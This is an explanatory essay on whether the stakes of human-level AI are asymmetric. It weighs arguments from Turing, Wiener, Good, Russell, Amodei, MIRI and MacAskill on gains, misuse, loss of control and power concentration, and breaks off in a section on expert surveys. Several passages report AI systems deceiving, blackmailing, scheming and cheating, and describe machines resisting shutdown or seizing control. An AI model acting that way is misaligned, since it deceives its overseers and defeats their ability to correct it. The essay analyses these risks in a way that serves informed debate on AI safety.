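# Are the Stakes of Human-Level AI Asymmetric? Benefits, Damages and the Case for Acting Now

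## What does it mean to say that the stakes are asymmetric?

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Building it has been the long-term goal of AI research since the field began in the 1950s, and for most of that time the literature was about how to do so. A smaller body of writing is about what would happen afterwards. People who write about this argue that success could bring very large gains or an irreversible disaster, and many conclude that preparation should begin before anyone knows when such AI will arrive.

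The common claim that the stakes of human-level AI are asymmetric can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### The basic terms

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, is the best-known defender of the argument. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the goal as systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans perform well. He warns against picturing a single scale of intelligence that machines climb until they pass us. His examples are search engines, which have excellent memory but cannot plan, and chess programs, which can plan but have no memory. He expects that by the time one system is competent in every area, it will already be far ahead of people in many of them, because computers have more speed, memory and input bandwidth. On that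 view, there is no sharp line between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field.

Experts disagree about how close the field is to AGI. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, reported that his co-author Peter Norvig thought researchers had already created the basic template of AGI, much as the Wright brothers had for the aeroplane. Russell himself thought that many basic concepts were still missing, and that larger language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from text) would not supply them. Both judgements predate the systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence of how much work remains.

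Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A result is irreversible if no later decision can undo it.

The remaining terms come from the theory of choice under uncertainty. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Russell traces the advice to maximise expected value to the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money in the calculation with utility, a measure of what an outcome is worth to the person who receives it. This matters here because a tenfold rise in income need not be worth ten times as much to anyone. A high-variance outcome is one with real chances of both very good and very bad results.

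### From Turing to "what if we succeed?"

The worry predates computers. The timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a post on the web forum LessWrong, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world and called for every one of them to be destroyed.

Alan Turing gave the prediction its modern form in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on The '51 Society, a radio discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. In the passage that Russell quotes, Turing thought that machines, once they began to think, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". As Russell reconstructs the reasoning, intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species, so if they build something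 more intelligent than themselves, they must find a way to keep power, forever, over something more powerful than they are. In the quoted passage, Turing predicted who would end up in control, but did not address how good or bad the result would be or what anyone should do beforehand.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people might understand a machine's actions too late to correct them. He pointed to programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. People might be able in principle to understand everything such a machine did, but only long after it had finished. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output could go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote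 that where a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to intervene, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This early statement of the alignment problem links it to irreversibility, since a wrong purpose does the most damage where nobody can correct it in time. He also asked that human understanding of machines keep pace with their performance, and he called it naive to assume that faster use of new powers is always better.

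The statistician I. J. Good wrote about both the benefits and the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design still better ones. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Six years earlier, according to lukeprog, Good had written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

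Good also seems to have been early in drawing the practical conclusion. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good makes an argument much like the present-day one, that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine soon is small, the repercussions, "good or bad", would be so enormous that it is not too early to think about them. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

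In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that a scene in David Lodge's comic novel *Small World* led him to the subject. A young scholar asks a panel of famous literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and they have no answer because they have thought only about winning. Russell saw that one could ask the leaders of AI the same thing: "What if you succeed?" He and Norvig discussed the question in a closing section of the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, which described good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Russell remembers the picture at that time as fairly balanced, with enormous possible benefits on one side, and mass unemployment and the question of control on the other. By 2013 he had decided that "What if you succeed?" might be the most important question facing humanity.

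The argument reached a wide public in April 2014, when Russell, Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote about real AI in The Independent on the release of *Transcendence*, a film about superintelligent AI. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". If an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they asked, would humanity just reply that it would leave the lights on? They complained that almost no one outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and asked what people could do now to improve the odds.

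The alien comparison is a little unfair, because a message from space would make the arrival certain and roughly date it, while it is still uncertain whether and when human-level AI will arrive. Russell himself points out another difference, which is that people have some say over AI. This strengthens the case for preparing, since there is more to influence, but it also means that those who prepare can decide whether human-level AI is built at all.

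### Why failure drops out of the calculation

Debates about AI are usually about whether it will work, but Russell and his co-authors asked what would happen if it did. Russell describes two earlier AI bubbles. The first burst in the late 1960s, when early machine translation and machine learning disappointed, and the second burst when the expert systems of the 1980s proved inadequate for many of their tasks. Researchers lost funding and students lost interest (25 people took Russell's AI course in 1990, against more than 900 when he wrote the book), but the world outside computer science went on much as before. If failure changes so little, a decision about AI should depend on what follows success.

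A little notation makes this exact. Let p be the chance that human-level AI arrives within the period people are planning for. If it arrives, let q be the chance that things go well, G the gain in that case, and L the loss if things go badly. Measure everything against a world in which such AI never arrives, and count that world as zero. The expected value of the attempt is then

p × [qG − (1 − q)L].

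A failed attempt adds nothing to the expected value, so the chance of success, p, changes its size but not its sign. If the bracketed term is negative, the attempt is a bad bet when p is one per cent and a worse one when p is ninety per cent. Doubting that human-level AI is coming is therefore a reason to care less about the matter, but not a reason to think the outcome would be good.

The zero is an approximation. In 2024 Russell mentioned talk of investing a trillion dollars in a data centre, and the collapse of an industry on that scale would hurt far more people than the slump of 1990 did. AI that falls short of human level can also do harm. Russell blames the simple algorithms that choose what people see on social media for serious political damage. Other people dispute this strong claim, but it fits badly with the idea that only full success has consequences.

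### Four claims under one word

Russell's question directly supports the claim that success matters more than failure. This claim compares the sizes of G and L with zero, so it is true whenever at least one of them is very large. It does not favour caution, because an enthusiast who thinks that success would end poverty and disease can also accept it.

Calling the stakes asymmetric can mean that the possible loss, L, exceeds the possible gain, G. Whether it does depends on the starting point for measuring them and on whose lives one counts. Measured from the present, people now alive would lose everything they have in an extinction, but they could in principle gain many times that. Counting future generations makes the loss enormously larger, because extinction also removes every later chance of the same gains. Neither Good in 1970 nor the 2014 article claimed that the loss is larger. His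 phrase "good or bad" and the article's "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity" are both even-handed.

Extinction would be irreversible, while a delay in developing AI would not, and this difference holds whatever the size of the benefits and damages. Unlike Wiener's bottle manufacturer, who can start another business, an extinct species cannot try again. If the technology comes ten years late, people can still benefit from it afterwards. The claim is persuasive for humanity as a whole but less so for individuals, since someone who dies in those ten years of a disease that AI would have cured has lost that benefit for good.

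The stakes are asymmetric in that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Work that starts too early may be wasted or aimed at the wrong kind of machine, but work that starts too late may not help at all. Someone who wants human-level AI as soon as possible can agree with this and want the safety work to go faster too.

High variance establishes little of this, though it is sometimes taken to establish all of it. The following three gambles illustrate this. Their values are in arbitrary units, and variance is the average squared distance from the expected value.

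| Gamble | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | +100, chance 50% | −100, chance 50% | 0 | 10,000 |
| Large loss | +100, chance 90% | −900, chance 10% | 0 | 90,000 |
| Large gain | +900, chance 10% | −100, chance 90% | 0 | 90,000 |

The even gamble has high variance but is symmetric. If failure leaves everyone at zero, success matters more than failure, but the loss is no bigger than the gain. The other two gambles have the same expected value and variance but are skewed in opposite directions. We therefore can't tell which of these gambles AI resembles just from knowing that its possible outcomes lie far apart.

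The table also omits irreversibility, which can matter more than anything in it. If people could undo the bad outcome of the even gamble without any loss, they would keep the +100 half the time and return to zero the other half, so the gamble's expected value would be 50 instead of zero.

The case for preparing can rest on the distance between the good and bad outcomes alone, even if gain and loss are equal. Suppose that early work raises the chance of a good outcome, q, by ten percentage points. The benefit is p × 0.10 × (G + L), because each point of probability that moves from the bad outcome to the good one both avoids the loss and secures the gain. If human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving, and gain and loss are 100 each as in the even gamble, the benefit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 200, or 2 units. Preparation is then worthwhile if it uses up less than 2 units of value. The decision whether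 to build depends instead on whether qG exceeds (1 − q)L, so a case against building also has to consider how large the loss is relative to the gain.

To add timing to the same example, suppose that work begun only once AI's arrival is evident raises the chance of a good outcome by two points instead of ten. Its expected benefit is 0.4 units, but people pay for it only in the one case in ten where AI does arrive. If the work costs the same amount c either way, starting early is better when 2 − c is greater than 0.4 − 0.1c, that is, when c is below about 1.8. Above that, waiting is better. Whether starting late is worse than starting early therefore depends on how much less effective late preparation is and how much money waiting saves if AI never arrives.

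### The argument for acting now

With the claims separated, the full argument runs as follows.

1. Human-level AI is possible, and well-funded groups are trying to build it.
2. If they fail, the world stays roughly as it was, so decisions should turn on what follows if they succeed.
3. Success could bring very large gains or an irreversible disaster, and neither is too unlikely to count.
4. Work done beforehand can raise the chance of the good outcome.
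5. Nobody can say when success will come or how long the preparatory work will take, so work that begins only when success is in sight may finish too late.
6. Starting early costs little beside what it protects, and so preparation should start now.

Nowhere in these steps does anyone have to assume that the loss is larger than the gain.

The possibility claim in step 1 is the least disputed part of the argument. In 2024 Russell said that almost no one thinks machines beyond human ability are impossible, although a few years earlier he had complained that some of his colleagues were starting to deny the possibility. The 2014 article argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. Russell likes to answer confident denials with the example of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard read the report the next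 day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a fair warning against such denials, but it is only one case. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, were wrong in the other direction when they announced in 1957 that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future".

Step 2's claim that failure is harmless has had opponents from the start. Good was one of them, because if human survival depends on building the machine early, a world without it is not safe. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the point in more detail in a 1988 passage quoted by lukeprog. He granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but wanted to build them anyway, because sooner or later a lethal virus or an asteroid would come and only a more capable civilisation could deal with it. Showing that one of these dangers is large does not answer him,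 because the two have to be compared.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3, particularly how likely the disaster is. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that people are bad at writing down everything they care about, and that a sufficiently capable machine with an incomplete objective will take steps to stop them interfering. He considers a loss of control almost inevitable if AI development continues this way. His reasoning is careful, but there is no record of past cases from which anyone could check how likely a loss of control is.

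Step 4 requires that early work helps, and past research gives some evidence on whether it does. Russell and his colleagues have studied machines that must serve human preferences without knowing for certain what those preferences are. They have shown that such a machine has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off. They obtained this result well before it was needed, but it holds for a mathematical model, and in 2024 Russell conceded that nothing built on it was ready to replace commercial systems. The problem had also changed by then. Russell said that language models imitate people rather than optimise a fixed objective, and may pick up human goals of their own in the process. Research on machines with fixed objectives may therefore apply only in part to language models. Good had raised a more radical doubt about early work in 1982, when he would not rule out building the ultraintelligent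 machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that human beings could not.

On step 5, few people claim to know the date. John McCarthy, who helped found the field, guessed "five to 500 years" in 1977. The near end of that range supports an early start, while the far end suggests that most early work will need to be redone. Good wanted the safeguards discussed by 1980, but according to a 2014 account, hardly anyone was working on them even then. An association founded in 1970 would have had no such machine to study for decades, though it would also have cost very little.

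That is why step 6 depends so heavily on what people mean by preparation. Good asked for an association, and the 2014 piece called mainly for research. Russell now wants much more: before deploying a system, developers would have to show that it will not cross certain lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. He reports that companies object that they cannot make such guarantees with their present technology. A research association costs little. But a rule that keeps systems off the market until somebody invents a different way to build them could delay the gains for years, so it cannot be defended by saying that "it costs little".

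## What could be gained, and what could be lost?

Writers usually estimate the gains from human-level AI in dollars or years of medical progress. Those who write about the losses mostly describe how they could happen, because nobody has a dollar figure for extinction. This difference can make the gains look better established than they are. The estimates of the gains depend on how fast AI could change an economy or a laboratory, and economists' answers differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

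### Raising the whole world's income

Russell estimates the value of giving everyone on Earth a living standard that people in a rich country would call respectable, leaving out speculative gains such as endless life and faster-than-light travel. He sets that standard at the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. World GDP would then have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He converts the extra $674 trillion a year into a single sum by discounting future income at 5% a year, on the usual reasoning that money later is worth less than money now. A constant perpetual income is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so the total is $674 trillion ÷ 0.05, or about $13,500 trillion ($13.5 quadrillion). The total falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the change takes ten years to phase in, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty.

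The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2% the same income would be worth about $34 quadrillion, and at 10% less than $7 quadrillion. But the assumed speed of growth is harder to believe. The last tenfold rise in world GDP per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, at about 1.2% a year. A tenfold rise in twenty years would require growth of about 12% a year, and in ten years about 26%, but the world economy has never grown nearly that fast.

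Russell thinks that AI could do this without any revolutionary inventions. People already know how to build bridges, raise crop yields and teach children to read, but each project needs many specialists and an organisation to coordinate them. General-purpose AI would have all their skills, and anyone could use it. He concedes that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology, and that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become more expensive. Hoarding is a bigger problem for his estimate than it looks, because the calculation counts every extra dollar equally, although a dollar is worth much more to a poor person than to a rich one. If the world reached $750 trillion with nearly all the increase in a few hands, the calculation would still give $13.5 quadrillion, even though most people would be little better off.

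### A century of medicine in a decade

The boldest detailed claim about health is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the first 5 to 10 years after what he calls powerful AI exists. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

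He reasons from the rate of major discoveries in biology, which he estimates at perhaps one a year. These are usually tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and he estimates that they drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. As evidence, he points out that the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes in general.

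The CRISPR story is suggestive, but hindsight makes it look more convincing than it should. We remember the overlooked connection that worked, but we don't know how many equally plausible ones would have led nowhere. Someone would have had to test those in a laboratory too, which takes time.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one, because cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data are often missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. Even his main forecast is demanding. If a share b of the time in a line of research is waiting that nobody can shorten, then infinitely fast thinking speeds the work up by at most a factor of 1/b. Fitting 50 years into 10 therefore requires the waiting to be no more than 20% of the time, and fitting 100 years into 5 requires no more than 5%. Researchers can reduce the waiting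 by running many experiments at once, but only where one experiment does not need the result of another. Much of the forecast therefore depends on his belief that most major discoveries are independent of each other.

Drugs also have to go through trials, which Amodei argued in 2024 are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thought about a year per drug was realistic. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was more worried. A typical drug candidate spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he expected AI to overload that pipeline unless governments reformed it. He wanted regulators to decide now under what conditions they would accept AI simulations in place of some animal and dosing studies.

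Three months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, although he now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. This claim is bolder than the one from 2024, which counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI rather than from the present. It also fits badly with the pipeline he had just described, which takes seven to eight years. At that pace, a cure would have to enter the pipeline by about 2029 to reach patients by 2036, and nothing that enters today would emerge within five years. The forecast therefore requires both science and approval to become much faster.

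If he is right, the gain is enormous. His list includes preventing nearly all natural infectious disease, reducing cancer by 95% or more, curing most mental illness, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says that he didn't use a rigorous method to make the list, and that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI.

### Could the economy grow by 10% a year?

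According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, American GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, and productivity by about 2%. Some economists think AI could push growth to 10% a year or more.

An economy produces things with capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. It can build more machines, but it cannot build more people, so each extra machine eventually adds less, and long-run growth falls back to the pace of population and technology. If AI and robots can do nearly every job, investment buys workers as well as machines, and this limit disappears. Growth is then roughly

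(share of output reinvested) × (output per unit of capital) − (depreciation).

Suppose that an economy reinvests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If its capital is worth three years of output, it grows by 25 ÷ 3 − 5, or about 3% a year. If cheap AI workers let the same capital produce twice as much, it grows by about 12%. For full automation to produce explosive growth, the artificial workers therefore also have to be cheap compared with what they make. AI that improves technology, including AI itself, would then raise output per unit of capital repeatedly. This is the economic form of Good's intelligence explosion, and Amodei thinks it may greatly speed up growth.

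Daron Acemoglu (2025), an economist at MIT, reached a very different figure in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the productivity gain is the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. If AI affected 5% of the economy's tasks and made each 15% cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by 0.75% in total. Using existing estimates of what AI can do and how much it saves, he gets a productivity gain of roughly 0.05% a year. MIT reports that GDP would be 1.1% to 1.6% higher after ten years.

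His result and the case for explosive growth conflict less than they seem to. His calculation assumes the abilities of AI in the early 2020s, while human-level AI can by definition do nearly all intellectual work. If it affected 60% of tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give a gain of 30%, though the formula is reliable only for small changes. It also has little room for new things, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which is not just a cheaper way of doing an old task. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he distinguishes four ways in which AI could raise productivity but mainly counts two, automation and AI that makes human workers more productive. His estimate is a good reason to doubt that systems like the ones he studied will transform the economy in a decade, but it is weak evidence about how large the gain from human-level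 AI would be.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the case for 10% growth, because they would remain even with human-level AI. To use Amodei's example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does not help once the planes run out. Suppose that AI makes 80% of the economy's work free, and that people need the other 20%, such as physical construction or personal care, in fixed proportion to the rest. If everyone whom AI replaces moves into that remaining work, output can rise at most fivefold. The limit is lower if nobody can produce more of the scarce input, as with land. But a fivefold rise over twenty years would mean growth of more than 8% a year. Bottlenecks of this size would end a boom after some years rather than prevent it, and AI might find ways around some of them.

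The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about tasks. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI, and that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. By June, he said, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. These are large changes since 2023, and they make estimates based on older systems look dated. But Amodei runs an AI company and is describing his own industry, and more code does not necessarily mean more useful software.

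National productivity figures cannot yet show which forecast is right, because ordinary growth today is consistent with both. An effect of 0.05% a year is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations, and those who argue for explosive growth expect nothing dramatic until AI can do nearly everything. In medicine, the best-known success is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. Amodei calls it a proof of principle from a narrow tool, which seems fair, since knowing a protein's shape is still a long way from having a medicine.

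### Misuse by people

The abilities that would produce these gains could also do great harm. Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to work much faster than everyone else. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and one worry he lists is that these geniuses will work for anyone.

Few people today have the skill to make a biological weapon, and few of those want to. An AI that gave expert help to everyone would give that skill to people who already have the motive. By June 2026, Amodei thought that Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the most advanced systems pose real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow.

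Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it is spreading, but even an attack that killed millions would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. An existential catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone or damage civilisation beyond recovery, which is far harder to do.

Defenders will have powerful AI too, and could use it to detect outbreaks and design vaccines. This is the main objection, but defenders would still be slower than attackers, because a vaccine maker has to run trials, get regulatory approval and then produce billions of doses. Even the nine months that the COVID vaccines took would be a long time in a pandemic that someone had designed to be as deadly as possible.

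### Loss of control

Misuse is when an AI does what a bad person wants, but an AI may also do what nobody wants. In Russell's account, this happens because people give the machine an incomplete objective, much as people in stories about genies always use their third wish to undo the first two. The machine does not need to become conscious or invent its own goals to cause harm this way.

A capable machine might not let people undo what they asked for, since it can pursue its objective better if nobody can switch it off. The other kinds of disaster may or may not be permanent, but this one would happen partly because the machine stops people from reversing it.

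Many people find this far-fetched because developers train AI to follow instructions, and nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner turning on its owner. Amodei answers that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail, scheming, cheating and other behaviour their developers did not want. He compares training a model to growing something rather than building it. His examples show that AI can behave badly despite its training, but not that it could take over the world, which would require a system to pursue a harmful aim consistently over a long time and outwit everyone who tried to stop it.

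### Is disaster the default?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further, holding that disaster will happen unless governments prevent it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues in five steps that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

1. AI will not stop at human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips.
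2. Superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, because a system that can complete long and difficult projects has to choose its actions by what they lead to.
3. Its goals will very probably be the wrong ones. Training rewards good behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training.
4. Wrong goals in such a system would be lethal. It would not need to hate people, only to have a use for the resources they live on or a reason to stop them interfering.
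5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe.

The evidence for step 1 is good but limited. It shows that human ability is not a natural stopping point. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself, while most real work provides no such quick and reliable score. Step 3 matters most because if training usually gave AI systems roughly the right goals, a more capable system would do more good, and steps 1 and 2 would be welcome.

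Amodei rejects the claim that first principles show disaster to be inevitable, or even probable. He describes the pessimists as arguing that an AI trained on many kinds of task learns that power helps with all of them, and so seeks power in the real world. He thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal with total consistency. Research at Anthropic suggests instead that models pick up a wide range of human-like motives and personalities from the text they are trained on, and that later training mostly selects among these. Developers can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it does not have to work out the means itself.

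The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked much of the essay but thought it caricatured the more worried camp in places. He has a point, at least about MIRI. The steps in MIRI's argument require an AI to have the wrong goals, but not to have a single narrow goal. An AI with a mix of human motives could still be dangerous, as many people are.

Amodei largely accepts this. He suggests that a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve extinction because of how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game where the aim is to eliminate everyone else. He and MIRI agree that people could lose control of AI, but disagree about whether careful training would normally prevent it. Tests of current models can't fully settle this disagreement, because models behave differently in different situations, and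 a dangerous tendency might not appear until a system had real power.

### Seizure of power by a few

Solving alignment would not prevent this outcome and might make it easier, because an AI that reliably does what its users intend would be useful to someone planning a coup.

Every ruler so far has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. Amodei fears AI could remove this check. An army of autonomous drones would carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers might reject, and an AI could analyse information about every citizen to find those likely to resist. He thinks this could happen very quickly or in secret.

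Such a regime could last much longer than past ones. Dictatorships have ended when the army changed sides, when the people revolted, when the dictator died or when another country defeated them in a war. An army of machines would not change sides, and it could put down a revolt. AI might also lengthen people's lives, including those of dictators. If one government controlled the whole world, there would be no other country to defeat it.

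However, a group could seize power over the world only if it had a big lead over everyone else. As long as several companies and countries have AI of similar quality, they can keep each other in check. Amodei also hopes that AI can make democratic freedoms more secure. But a small lead might grow quickly once AI speeds up its own development. Competition between countries also does little to stop a coup inside one of them, because a government only needs to be stronger than its own citizens.

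### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without an attack, a coup or an AI rebellion. Companies would replace workers with AI because it was cheaper, and officials would follow its advice because it was usually better than their own. Each decision could be sensible, but together they could weaken ordinary people's influence, which depends largely on others needing them. Employers need their work, and governments need their taxes and military service. Once machines provided all of these, institutions would have less reason to care what people want.

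Amodei fears an economy that gets stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality. Reversing the change would be difficult because people would have lost the bargaining power they needed to do it. A company or country that went back to slower human decisions would also fall behind its competitors.

The natural reply is that people would still have votes and property. A fast-growing economy could easily afford to support them. Amodei suggests wage insurance at first and, if job losses last, a universal basic income or an investment account for everyone. Pensioners already live without working, and politicians pay close attention to them. The reply is strongest in stable democracies and weaker in countries where the government already lives on oil revenue and needs little consent from its citizens.

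People also disagree about whether this outcome would be a disaster. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future in which society gives digital beings the vote and they multiply until they are a large majority. If human values have a special importance, nearly everything worthwhile might be lost. Someone who thinks that digital minds matter as much as human ones might see nothing wrong with this future.

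### Outcomes worse than extinction

Extinction may not be the worst possibility. Some writers worry about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A cruel regime might last forever, or owners might run vast numbers of digital minds as ordinary software without knowing or caring that they suffer. Nobody knows whether digital minds could suffer. If they could, AI could cause a loss greater than the value of everything that extinction would destroy.

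### Surviving without flourishing

Humanity could avoid all of these disasters and still lose most of what it might have had, according to a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) separates the chance that humanity survives, S, from how good the future is if it does, F, as a fraction of the best future that people could realistically achieve. If an existential catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is S × F. Making survival certain would add (1 − S) × F, and making the future as good as possible would add S × (1 − F).

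| Chance of survival (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 16% | 1 |

The top three rows use MacAskill's figures, and the top one is close to what he believes. On those numbers, raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. This comparison depends heavily on F. In the bottom row, which is not his, a future in which we survive would be 80% as good as the best one, and the two problems are equally large.

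Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument helps explain why someone might think F is as low as 10%. They ask readers to imagine a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free, in a world without war where nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They call this a common-sense utopia and argue that it could still miss most of what is possible. It might be far too small, if a galaxy full of good lives is billions of times better than one solar system full of them. Its people might treat digital minds as property or misunderstand what makes a life go well. Most people in the past lived with slavery or the subjugation of women, and often did not see that these were wrong.

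Errors of this kind compound. If the value of a future is the product of ten factors, and a society scores 80% on each, it achieves only about 11% of the possible value (0.8^10).

One may doubt the way they measure value, though. In their definition, the best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than the other for certain. They accept the consequence that we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Most people would surely refuse that gamble, perhaps because they fail to grasp how good the best future could be, but they may also be right that a wonderful world is worth more than this measure allows. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against the related mistake of picturing a future with a tiny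 fraction of the best possible value as barren. Such a future might be our own world without its harm and pain.

The post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that MacAskill's model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, because it multiplies factors between zero and one and so can never give a negative value. MacAskill takes s-risks seriously but mostly sets them aside in the series. The post also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future could have 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving. A model whose answer changes so much with the number of factors can't be used to decide how to divide a budget. The model does illustrate well the simpler point that avoiding disaster does not guarantee a very good future.

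A narrow target can still be easy to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that nobody yet knows how to improve the distant future in this way. He suggests, among other things, preventing a concentration of power and giving AI good values, so that it does more than obey.

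Some of these choices may be as permanent as extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first settlers of other star systems to claim nearly all the resources humanity can ever reach. They think this could begin within years or decades if AI brings rapid industrial growth. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, later generations may regret that rule but have no way to start again.

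## How far apart are the possible outcomes, and how likely are the extremes?

Human-level AI is a high-variance bet only if the very good and the very bad outcomes both have a real chance of happening. A long list of possible benefits and disasters does not show this, because most possible outcomes never happen. There are no past cases to count, so nearly all the evidence is people's judgement.

Disagreement between experts is also different from uncertainty about the outcome. If half of all researchers were sure of utopia and the other half were sure of extinction, none of them would think humanity was gambling, though an outsider who didn't know which half to believe would still face a gamble. The most direct support for the high-variance claim comes from individual researchers who think both extremes could happen.

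### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

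The most quoted question is about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. These high answers pull the mean well above the median.

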